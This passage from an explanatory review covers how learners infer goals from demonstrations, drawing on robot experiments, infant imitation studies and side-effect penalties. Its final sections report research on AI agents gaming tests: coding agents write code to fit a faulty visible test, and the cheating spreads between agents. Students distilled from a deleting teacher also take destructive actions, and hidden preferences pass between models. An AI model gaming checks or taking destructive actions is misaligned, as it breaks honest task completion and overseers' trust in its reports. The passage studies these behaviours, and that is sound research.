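Huang and colleagues tested their rule on videos of people cooking in a mock kitchen. The cook poured soup or spam into a bowl and heated the bowl on a stove, but a cracker box, mustard bottle or sugar box blocked one of these steps. In half of the 24 tasks, the goal also included putting the blocking object in a particular place. There were four videos of each task, 96 in all.

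Their program tracks every object, cuts the video into stretches in which only one object moves, and lists what each movement achieved. Moving the cracker box may both put it in the storage area and clear a path for the bowl. A motion planner finds the shortest path that would achieve each result, and the program compares these paths with the one the box took. Suppose the storage area begins 20 cm away, but the box has to move 30 cm before the bowl can get past. If the cook moves it exactly 30 cm, the last 10 cm would be unnecessary for storage, so the cook probably just wanted the box out of the way.

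The program then drops anything that was only a step towards a later aim. The table compares the program with other ways of listing the goal. Precision is the share of listed facts that belonged to the true goal, and recall is the share of the true goal that was listed.

| What the program lists as the goal | Precision | Recall | Goal exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the last frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0% |
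| Every change, minus steps towards later changes | 0.74 | 0.96 | 24% |
| Changes that a statistical model picks out | 0.76 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Changes made efficiently, ignoring "out of the way" | 0.90 | 0.84 | 29% |
| Huang and colleagues' full method | 0.88 | 0.91 | 47% |

A list of all the changes includes nearly everything the cook wanted, plus some changes the cook didn't care about. These extras are harmless if the learner is only collecting skills, but a robot that has to reproduce the cook's goal would do unnecessary work. In a real kitchen, Huang and colleagues' robot cooked the spam and left the sugar box alone, because the box was already out of the way and its position wasn't part of the goal.

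Even the full method got the goal wrong in some respect more than half the time. It also had an advantage that CLIC's learner lacks, because Huang and colleagues assume that the cook is trying to make the goal clear, and Bob isn't.

### Programs as goals

Choosing between two explanations is easier than thinking of them. A person who puts a spatula and then a brush upright in a pot might be following the rule "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order", which a short list of candidate explanations is unlikely to include. Zandonati and colleagues therefore have a vision-language model write the candidates as short Python programs. Each program takes a description of a scene and returns the goals, their order and any constraints, so the robot can apply the same program to a room with different objects.

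A planner then scores each program. It checks that the demonstration satisfies the program, then simulates other ways to satisfy it and judges whether the demonstrator chose a sensible one. It also favours specific programs. Suppose a person moves a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright, and only 2% of the easy ways to move it there would keep it upright. The demonstration is then about 50 times as probable under "keep it upright and put it on the coaster" as under "put it on the coaster". The language model receives the scores and revises its candidates over several rounds.

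In a two-dimensional test world, the method succeeded at 30% of new instances of spatial tasks after one demonstration and 59% after three. The same language model without the planner's scores succeeded at 19% and 22%. Tasks with conditions or counting were harder. After three demonstrations, the method succeeded at 24% of them, compared with 14% for the language model without the scores. People who watched the videos often failed to work out the rule too, and the method did better with three demonstrations than people did with one.

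The method found the correct program for three of four long tidying tasks with a real robot arm, after either one or three demonstrations. Its plans for new scenes were right 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the 57% fell to 10%. These figures leave out dropped objects and missed grasps, which caused further failures when the arm carried out the plans. Four tasks are very few, but the size of the drop suggests that judging efficiency contributed a lot.

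### Many agents with different tastes

The people in these experiments were demonstrating a task. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) deals with demonstrators more like Bob, who have their own goals, may not be experts and have no reason to teach. The paper's example is a self-driving car surrounded by drivers with different destinations and habits.

The method assumes that all agents respond to the same features of the world but value them differently. In a grid of coloured coins, the features $\Phi(s,a)$ might be the number of red and green coins an agent picks up on a step. Each agent $k$ has a list of preferences $w_k$, and its reward is $\Phi(s,a) \cdot w_k$, the sum of the features weighted by its preferences. The successor features $\Psi_k(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual.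 Its Q-value is therefore

$$Q_k(s,a) = \Psi_k(s,a) \cdot w_k$$

The learner starts with none of these quantities. It adjusts $\Psi_k$ and $w_k$ until the resulting Q-values predict each agent's actions. It then searches for features that account for the change in $\Psi_k$ from one step to the next, so that $\Phi(s,a) \approx \Psi_k(s,a) - \gamma \Psi_k(s',a')$.

Once the learner has the successor features, it can evaluate other agents' habits by its own preferences. Suppose going left and continuing like Ann would yield 0.9 red coins and 0.1 green, while going right and continuing like Bob would yield 0.2 red and 0.7 green. A learner that cares only about green coins values these options at 0.1 and 0.7, so it goes right. $\Psi$ includes the green coins whether Bob was after them or picked them up on his way to something else. The method can therefore use Bob's incidental outcomes, although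 it also infers what he wants.

Filos and colleagues tested the inferred rewards by training new agents on them. On a scale where 1 is the score of an agent trained on the true rewards, these agents scored 0.92 at a roundabout (against 0.85 for the best rival method), 0.77 in the coin grid (against 0.73) and 0.35 in a fruit-collecting game (against 0.37). They also tested the full method on three new combinations of coin rewards. It scored 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 without practice, and the maximum of 1.0 on all three after one episode. An imitation method scored 0, 0 and −1.0 after one episode and needed up to 100 to catch up. When the other cars on a simulated highway stood still, the full method learned about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, while pure imitation did badly.

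The learner must see the other agents' actions and know which agent produced each trajectory. It also assigns each agent a single set of preferences, so if Bob works on the jigsaw one day and the lock the next, it will infer that he moderately likes both, unless someone separates his trajectories by purpose.

### What infants copy

In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), 20 infants watched an adult perform two-step actions on objects that then did something interesting. The adult said "There!" to mark some actions as intentional and "Woops!" to mark others as accidental. The infants copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones, whereas a learner like CLIC's would have copied both kinds equally. The infants still copied some accidental actions, so at most they gave them less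 weight.

Parents' reports put this ability near the upper end of that age range. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a questionnaire study by Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), half of children understood other people's mistakes by 18 to 19 months. Earlier, by six to seven months, half were copying others to achieve the same goal, such as pressing a button to make a toy play a song.

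Infants also copy the means only some of the time. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, by Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. If the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants usually just put it in the house. If there was no house, they copied the hopping. Without an obvious outcome, the movement itself was the best candidate for what the adult meant.

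A 2002 experiment by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király seemed to show that infants also judge efficiency. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead, and 14-month-olds were more likely to copy this when her hands were free than when she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. The usual explanation is that infants infer she must have had some reason to use her head when her hands were free, but had no choice when they were occupied. This is the same reasoning as in the sofa example, and it need not involve thoughts about the adult's mind. In *What should a robot learn from an infant*, Gergely proposes that one-year-olds interpret actions without attributing mental states to anyone.

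Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment and found the same gap. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and four of 14 when they were not. The researchers suspected that seeing an adult wrapped in a blanket had distracted the second group. So with a third group, the adult put on the blanket five minutes earlier and played with the infants while wearing it. These infants had more time to notice that her hands were occupied, but 11 of 15 copied the head touch.

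That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that infants were reasoning about efficiency. A fourth test gave a less clear result. When the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table, eight of 15 infants copied her, a rate not significantly different from that of either original group. With about 15 infants per group, these experiments can detect only large effects.

Other evidence is mixed. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, a 2023 review, describes chimpanzees that copied an odd way of switching on a light only when the experimenter's hands were free. But *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors* (2012) reports that when an adult hit a cup with her elbow, although her hands were free, infants of the same age used their hands instead.

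Every infant in Beisert and colleagues' experiment also touched the lamp by hand, whatever the adult had done. There is therefore stronger evidence that infants reproduce outcomes in their own way than that they work out why an adult chose a method.

Knowing the goal in advance seems to help infants learn from a demonstration. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use*, Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment in which 70 infants aged 16 months had to use a rake to get a toy car. An ordinary demonstration helped them little. They used the rake on the car more often if the adult first tried and failed to reach the car and said "I can't get it". Control groups made it unlikely that the extra arm movement or extra attention to the car explained the difference. In *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues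 (2025) tracked the eyes of 104 infants aged 12 months while an adult put a hat on a toy pig. Imitation was related to how early infants looked at where the hat was going, although their general cognitive development partly explained the link.

Young children sometimes copy steps that don't help produce the result, which psychologists call over-imitation. According to Subiaul, great apes are more likely to reach the same goal in their own way. Over-imitation may be a reasonable policy for a learner that can't yet tell which steps matter, even though it looks like a failure to infer the goal.

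### When the learner needs to know

Outcome copying requires no theory of the demonstrator. If the door opened because of what Bob did, "door open" is a correct label whether he is efficient, clumsy or confused. Intention inference needs a list of candidate goals, a prior over them and an estimate of how efficient the demonstrator is, and a mistake in any of these can produce the wrong goal. Outcome copying also yields more skills. In CLIC's nested world, a learner that correctly inferred Bob's goal and ignored everything else would have labelled each trajectory with one object instead of up to six.

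A list of outcomes is of little use to a learner that has to help. Suppose Bob walks towards a closed window with his arms full and stops in front of it. He has changed nothing, so CLIC has nothing to store. Huang and colleagues' formula also works for unfinished paths, because it counts the remaining distance. Suppose Bob has taken four of the six steps to the window, and a bookshelf that was six steps away is now ten steps away. If he wanted the shelf, his route would be eight steps longer than necessary. The window is therefore a far better guess, and the learner can open it for him.

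The learner may also need to know what to leave alone, which is harder. If it infers that Bob wanted the window open and knocked over the vase by accident, it won't treat knocking over vases as a goal. But it still doesn't know whether he would mind a broken vase, since not aiming to break one is consistent with both indifference and strong dislike. Detours can also provide evidence of what Bob wants to avoid, such as when he walks around a wet floor he could have crossed. Zandonati and colleagues' programs can express such constraints, but the learner can infer one only if Bob passes up an easier route, so a demonstration in which he never goes near the vase provides no evidence about it.

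### Practise first, infer later

A learner can first learn to reach many outcomes and then infer which one somebody wants. Wantlin and colleagues' program works this way, although it learns its skills by practising alone instead of from a demonstrator. It records the states it has visited and chooses the most unusual ones as goals. As it practises, it trains a goal-conditioned policy and a second network that infers the goal from a trajectory. The second network needs no outside labels, because the program itself chose the goal for each attempt. When somebody later provides a single demonstration, the second network infers the goal and the policy pursues it.

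The second network estimates the goal from each step of the demonstration and combines the estimates, so it can start before the demonstration is over. Wantlin and colleagues prove that this approach identifies the right goal in principle, because it accounts for some goals being harder to reach than others. They also prove that an earlier method, which averages over the states a demonstrator passes through, can confuse two different goals. In the wedding example, that average would give the flight twice as much weight as the wedding.

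In simulated tasks such as moving a four-legged robot to a target, the program earned a larger share of the demonstrator's reward than the earlier method. It also did better than a simple method that finds the most similar state in the demonstration and repeats the action taken there. However, the demonstrators in these tasks were policies trained with much the same algorithm as the learner, so their behavior fit the assumptions of its inference network. Using the last state of the demonstration as the goal also worked well, because these demonstrators went to their goals and stayed there. After Wantlin and colleagues added height and speed to the description of a goal, the program also outperformed the earlier method at imitating agents that a different algorithm had trained to run or jump.

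CLIC's learner could take the same second step. It already has a policy for each object it has mastered, so it could use those objects as the candidates when it infers what Bob wants from watching him. But each of its goals covers only one object. If Bob wants both the lamp on and the window open, the learner could recognise either goal separately but has no candidate that combines them.

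## What the learner can do afterwards, and what it tends to do

In one sense, watching Bob gives CLIC's learner no new goals, because Fournier and colleagues fixed its list of objects and values in advance. Bob only affects which of the listed goals the learner can reach. After watching a Bob who aimed at objects 5 and 6, the learner can operate object 2 if somebody gives it that goal. This is an acquired ability, whereas an acquired tendency would be a change in how often the learner operates object 2 unprompted. CLIC's competence score measures only ability, because it counts only attempts at the goal in question.

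### Three learners and a vase

Suppose a cleaner dusts along a shelf to its far end. The direct way takes four steps and tips over a vase, while the careful way takes six and leaves the vase standing. In 100 recordings, the cleaner goes the careful way 80 times and the direct way 20 times. Three learners watch every recording.

The first is a plain behavioural cloner, which copies the mixture. It knocks over the vase in about a fifth of its dusting attempts, and it has no input for requesting a higher or lower rate.

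The second is a goal-conditioned learner trained like CLIC's. It stores the 20 direct recordings under two goals, "shelf dusted" and "vase down", and the 80 careful ones only under the first. It can now knock over the vase on command. With enough practice, it will probably also break the vase nearly every time somebody asks it only to dust. The reward for dusting depends only on the dust, and with a discount of 0.9, the direct way has a value of −2.71 and the careful way −4.10, so Q-learning favours the direct way. The margin loss favours the careful way, which the cleaner took more often, but CLIC applies that loss in only 100 updates for every 5,000 without it.

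The third learner also picks its own goals by learning progress, so it may practise knocking over the vase unprompted. Because CLIC makes some choices at random, the learner would still pick the vase in about one attempt in 30 if there were six objects, even after mastering this goal. In a house, unlike in a simulation, the vase can't be reset after each attempt. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) similarly argues that an AI driven by curiosity alone might explore unsafe domains simply because they are new.

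### How far a separate label helps

Relabelling still has an advantage, because the other two learners have separate labels for the dusting and the fall, while the cloner has a single habit that includes both. If the cleaner had walked two steps out of the way and bumped into the vase there, Q-learning would drop the detour from dusting and keep it for "vase down". Relabelling therefore separates a side effect from a task when the side effect adds steps, but when it saves steps, as on the shelf, the learner has a reason to include it.

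A designer could add the vase to the dusting goal by asking for a dusted shelf and a standing vase. Fournier and colleagues left goals involving several objects for later work. Their reward formula would first have to use absolute errors, so that the error from a fallen vase couldn't cancel out the error from an undusted shelf. With the new goal and this change, the direct way never reaches the goal, so its value falls to −10 and the learner takes the careful way.

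But this only works if the goal list can represent the difference. If the list has one entry for the shelf and everything on it, marked either dusty or clean, the fall has no label and its movements stay in the dusting demonstrations. If the list records only the vase's position, smashing the vase on the floor and setting it down there get the same label. Even a detailed list doesn't mark any outcome as unwanted. The learner stores "vase down" in the same format as "shelf dusted", so somebody has to know that the vase matters and write that into the goal.

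Experiments with language models have tested whether labelling a behaviour in the training prompt can keep it separate from everything else the model learns. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) covers models trained on insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations too. When the training prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the trained models very rarely misbehaved without that prompt. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour out, and so to some degree did prompts about writing code, even one that asked for secure code. A different paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a milder test with training answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model was later almost as playful as after ordinary training but had picked up almost none of the brevity.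 A label can therefore leave a model able to produce a behaviour but less inclined to, though other prompts may still bring it out.

### Restricting the goals

The simplest safeguard is to remove "vase down" from the list of goals that a user may command or the learner may choose. This stops the third learner from practising it. If the program also makes no copies under that goal, the learner never trains on it.

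When goals are written in words, no one can list them all in advance, so some robot systems check each goal against written rules. In *AutoRT* (2024), a language model proposes tasks for a fleet of more than 20 robots, and a "Robot Constitution" instructs it to avoid tasks that are unsafe or that a robot's body can't perform, such as those that need two arms. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) has a model derive the rules from images, 765 in all, and then checks whether an instruction violates the constitution in its context. Checks like these can block an instruction such as "smash the vase", but they are much less likely to prevent harm that comes from how the robot carries out a harmless instruction such as "dust the shelf".

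An agent can also stop before a risky action and ask for confirmation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes training language-model agents to do this before they use tools with lasting effects. Agents that had never seen descriptions of those effects learned to associate asking with the tools' names, and they asked much less often when the tools were unfamiliar. One of the paper's remedies is to include the effects in each tool's description.

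### Reading costs from what people left alone

A more general approach is to penalise the agent for changing things. For example, relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so the agent is penalised. However, the agent is also penalised for irreversible changes that people want.

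Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, try to work out which changes people mind. When a robot arrives in a room where somebody has been living, that person has already arranged the room to suit themselves. If a vase in the middle of the room is still intact, they have probably been walking around it. The robot needs no recording of this, only the state $s_0$ that it finds. For each candidate set of preferences $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the past trajectories that could have led to that state:

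$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The learner then picks the preferences that make the state most probable and adds them to the reward for its task. Suppose a person who didn't care about the vase would break it on 20% of walks across the room, and a careful person never would. After one walk, an intact vase is 1.25 times as probable if the person is careful as if they are not. After 20 walks, it is about 87 times as probable.

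Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small grid worlds. The robot's stated task was usually to reach a door.

| Test | Stated task only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | works | works | works |
| Fragile toy train that moves by itself | fails | fails | works | works |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | fails | fails | fails | works |
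| Train needs a battery, and the task doesn't mention it | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Vase that the resident never had reason to pass | fails | works | works | fails |

In the second test, the robot penalized for any change broke the train to stop it from moving. In the last test, the resident's route never went near the vase, so the vase's survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and then it avoided breaking the vase.

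The method depends on the vase still being intact. If the cleaner breaks it by accident, the same reasoning wrongly suggests that the cleaner is indifferent to it. If a careful person breaks the vase on 1% of walks and an indifferent person on 20%, a break on the first walk is 20 times as probable if the person is indifferent. A learner that watched the accident would have to recognise it as an accident, which requires inferring the cleaner's intention. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot a complete model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features, including the number of broken vases. The feature list raises the same problem as the goal list, since the robot can't infer a preference about something its features don't describe.

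In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) avoided hand-written features for simulated robots by training networks to represent the state and simulate backwards from it. From a single snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, their program learned to balance fairly well. With ten snapshots of the cheetah running backwards, it reached 59% of the original policy's score, but a much simpler method that rewarded similarity to the snapshots reached 96%. The backward models were hard to train. The robot tests also measured how well the program reproduced skills, not whether it avoided damage, so they provide little evidence that the safeguard works outside small grids.

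Recordings of Bob give a learner more information than a single state would, but it still has to separate what he was doing from what he was avoiding. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that methods for inferring constraints from demonstrations usually need the task reward in advance, and Bob's is hidden. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for preferences that people with different tasks share. If the cleaner, the cook and the electrician all walk around the vase, avoiding it probably isn't part of anyone's job.

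### A preference passed on through numbers

In all these cases, the learner picks up an outcome visible in the recording. Language models can also pick up tendencies that don't appear in their training examples. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, July 2025) reported this effect, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and the teacher then writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a second model, the student, on what remains. The student then prefers owls too. The effect also occurs with code and written reasoning. It occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

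Blank and colleagues explain this with a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations. The owl prompt acts much like one. It makes the teacher talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to match the numbers acquires a similar vector, which affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, nearly all the effect disappeared. The vector affects each model's numbers differently, which would explain why the preference rarely passes between different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that in a very small model, the frequencies of the numbers alone accounted for 40–92% of the effect.

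The student doesn't always end up with exactly the teacher's preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 tests with colours, animals and cities, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on a training shortcut called LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A number called the rank sets the addition's size. They tested a preference for wolves in an open model that originally named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead, subliminal learning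 disappeared. The rank-32 student also named wolves only 12.9% of the time when the researchers left out the standard opening prompt used in training. Blank and colleagues likewise found the effect only with low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's commercial models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so it's unclear whether the objection applies to those results.

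### Safe examples from a teacher that deletes

A preference for owls is harmless. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a more worrying tendency in agents that manage files and accounts. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing files, and the researchers discarded every plan that matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete" or "purge". They trained students on the rest and gave them 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Their measure is a direct definition of a tendency:

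$$P_{\text{del}} = \text{average over ambiguous tasks } t \text{ of } \pi(\text{destructive action} \mid t)$$

The table shows the results for students that started from the same model as their teacher. In the last column, the agents could look things up first and their actions took effect.

| Model tested | Plans that chose a destructive action first | Episodes that ended with something destroyed |
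|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to use reversible tools | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Part of the rise in the first column comes from training on short plans, which teaches a student to act at once regardless of who wrote them. That part largely disappears when the agents can investigate, but the difference due to the deleting teacher remains. This difference varies a lot, with three training runs giving 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in the first column. The training also used LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' objection may apply here too.

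CLIC could not have produced this result, because its rule stores an outcome only if the outcome occurs in the recording, and these students' recordings contained no deletions. The teacher's plans were milder than comparable ones from the teacher with reversible tools, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. The original model could already delete things, and it picked a destructive action 77% of the time when it had only one harmless alternative. Learning from the teacher changed what students did by default when the instructions left the choice open, but they nearly always obeyed instructions that forbade destruction.

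Dang and colleagues couldn't find what transmits the tendency. The filter is one possible cause. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the selection of tasks that remained may contain a signal that checking each plan individually would miss.

Ordinary training on a teacher's answers can also pass on both ability and tendency. *Imprinting* (2026) compared teachers that accept more harm with teachers that avoid it. Students got better at the task they were trained on and also shifted towards their own teacher's attitude to harm.

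### Cheating that spreads between agents

A tendency can spread even without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

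When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The result was the same when Vaid planted the cheat in the record (81 of 84 agents cheated), so the difference probably isn't just due to cheating agents having similar teammates or harder problems.

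The record shows both working code and its approval, so it could have taught agents how to cheat or made them more likely to do so. Several results point to the second. When lone agents saw no cheat but read one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, so many already knew how. When agents did see a cheat, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was the same. But 68% is still high, and an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats didn't prevent 59 agents from cheating after they had seen a cheat. Vaid accepts that the code itself may also help, because it shows a way to pass a test that every correct solution fails.

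The effect differed greatly between models. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without an accepted cheat in view and 86% of the time with one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task had the same kind of faulty test. Vaid also notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in tests by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026). In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, they trained small open models in ways that brought out cheating and found that these agents induced it in stronger commercial models.

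Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. In small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

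Here too, no program relabels anything with a new goal, as CLIC would by storing a teammate's cheat as a demonstration of "visible tests pass" and using it when someone commanded that goal. Vaid's agents had their task and the rule against cheating from the start, and the record changed how often they broke the rule. The record didn't change the models' weights, so the tendency lasted only as long as the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. If a developer trained a model on records containing accepted cheats, the tendency might last, as it did in Dang and colleagues' students, but Vaid didn't test this.
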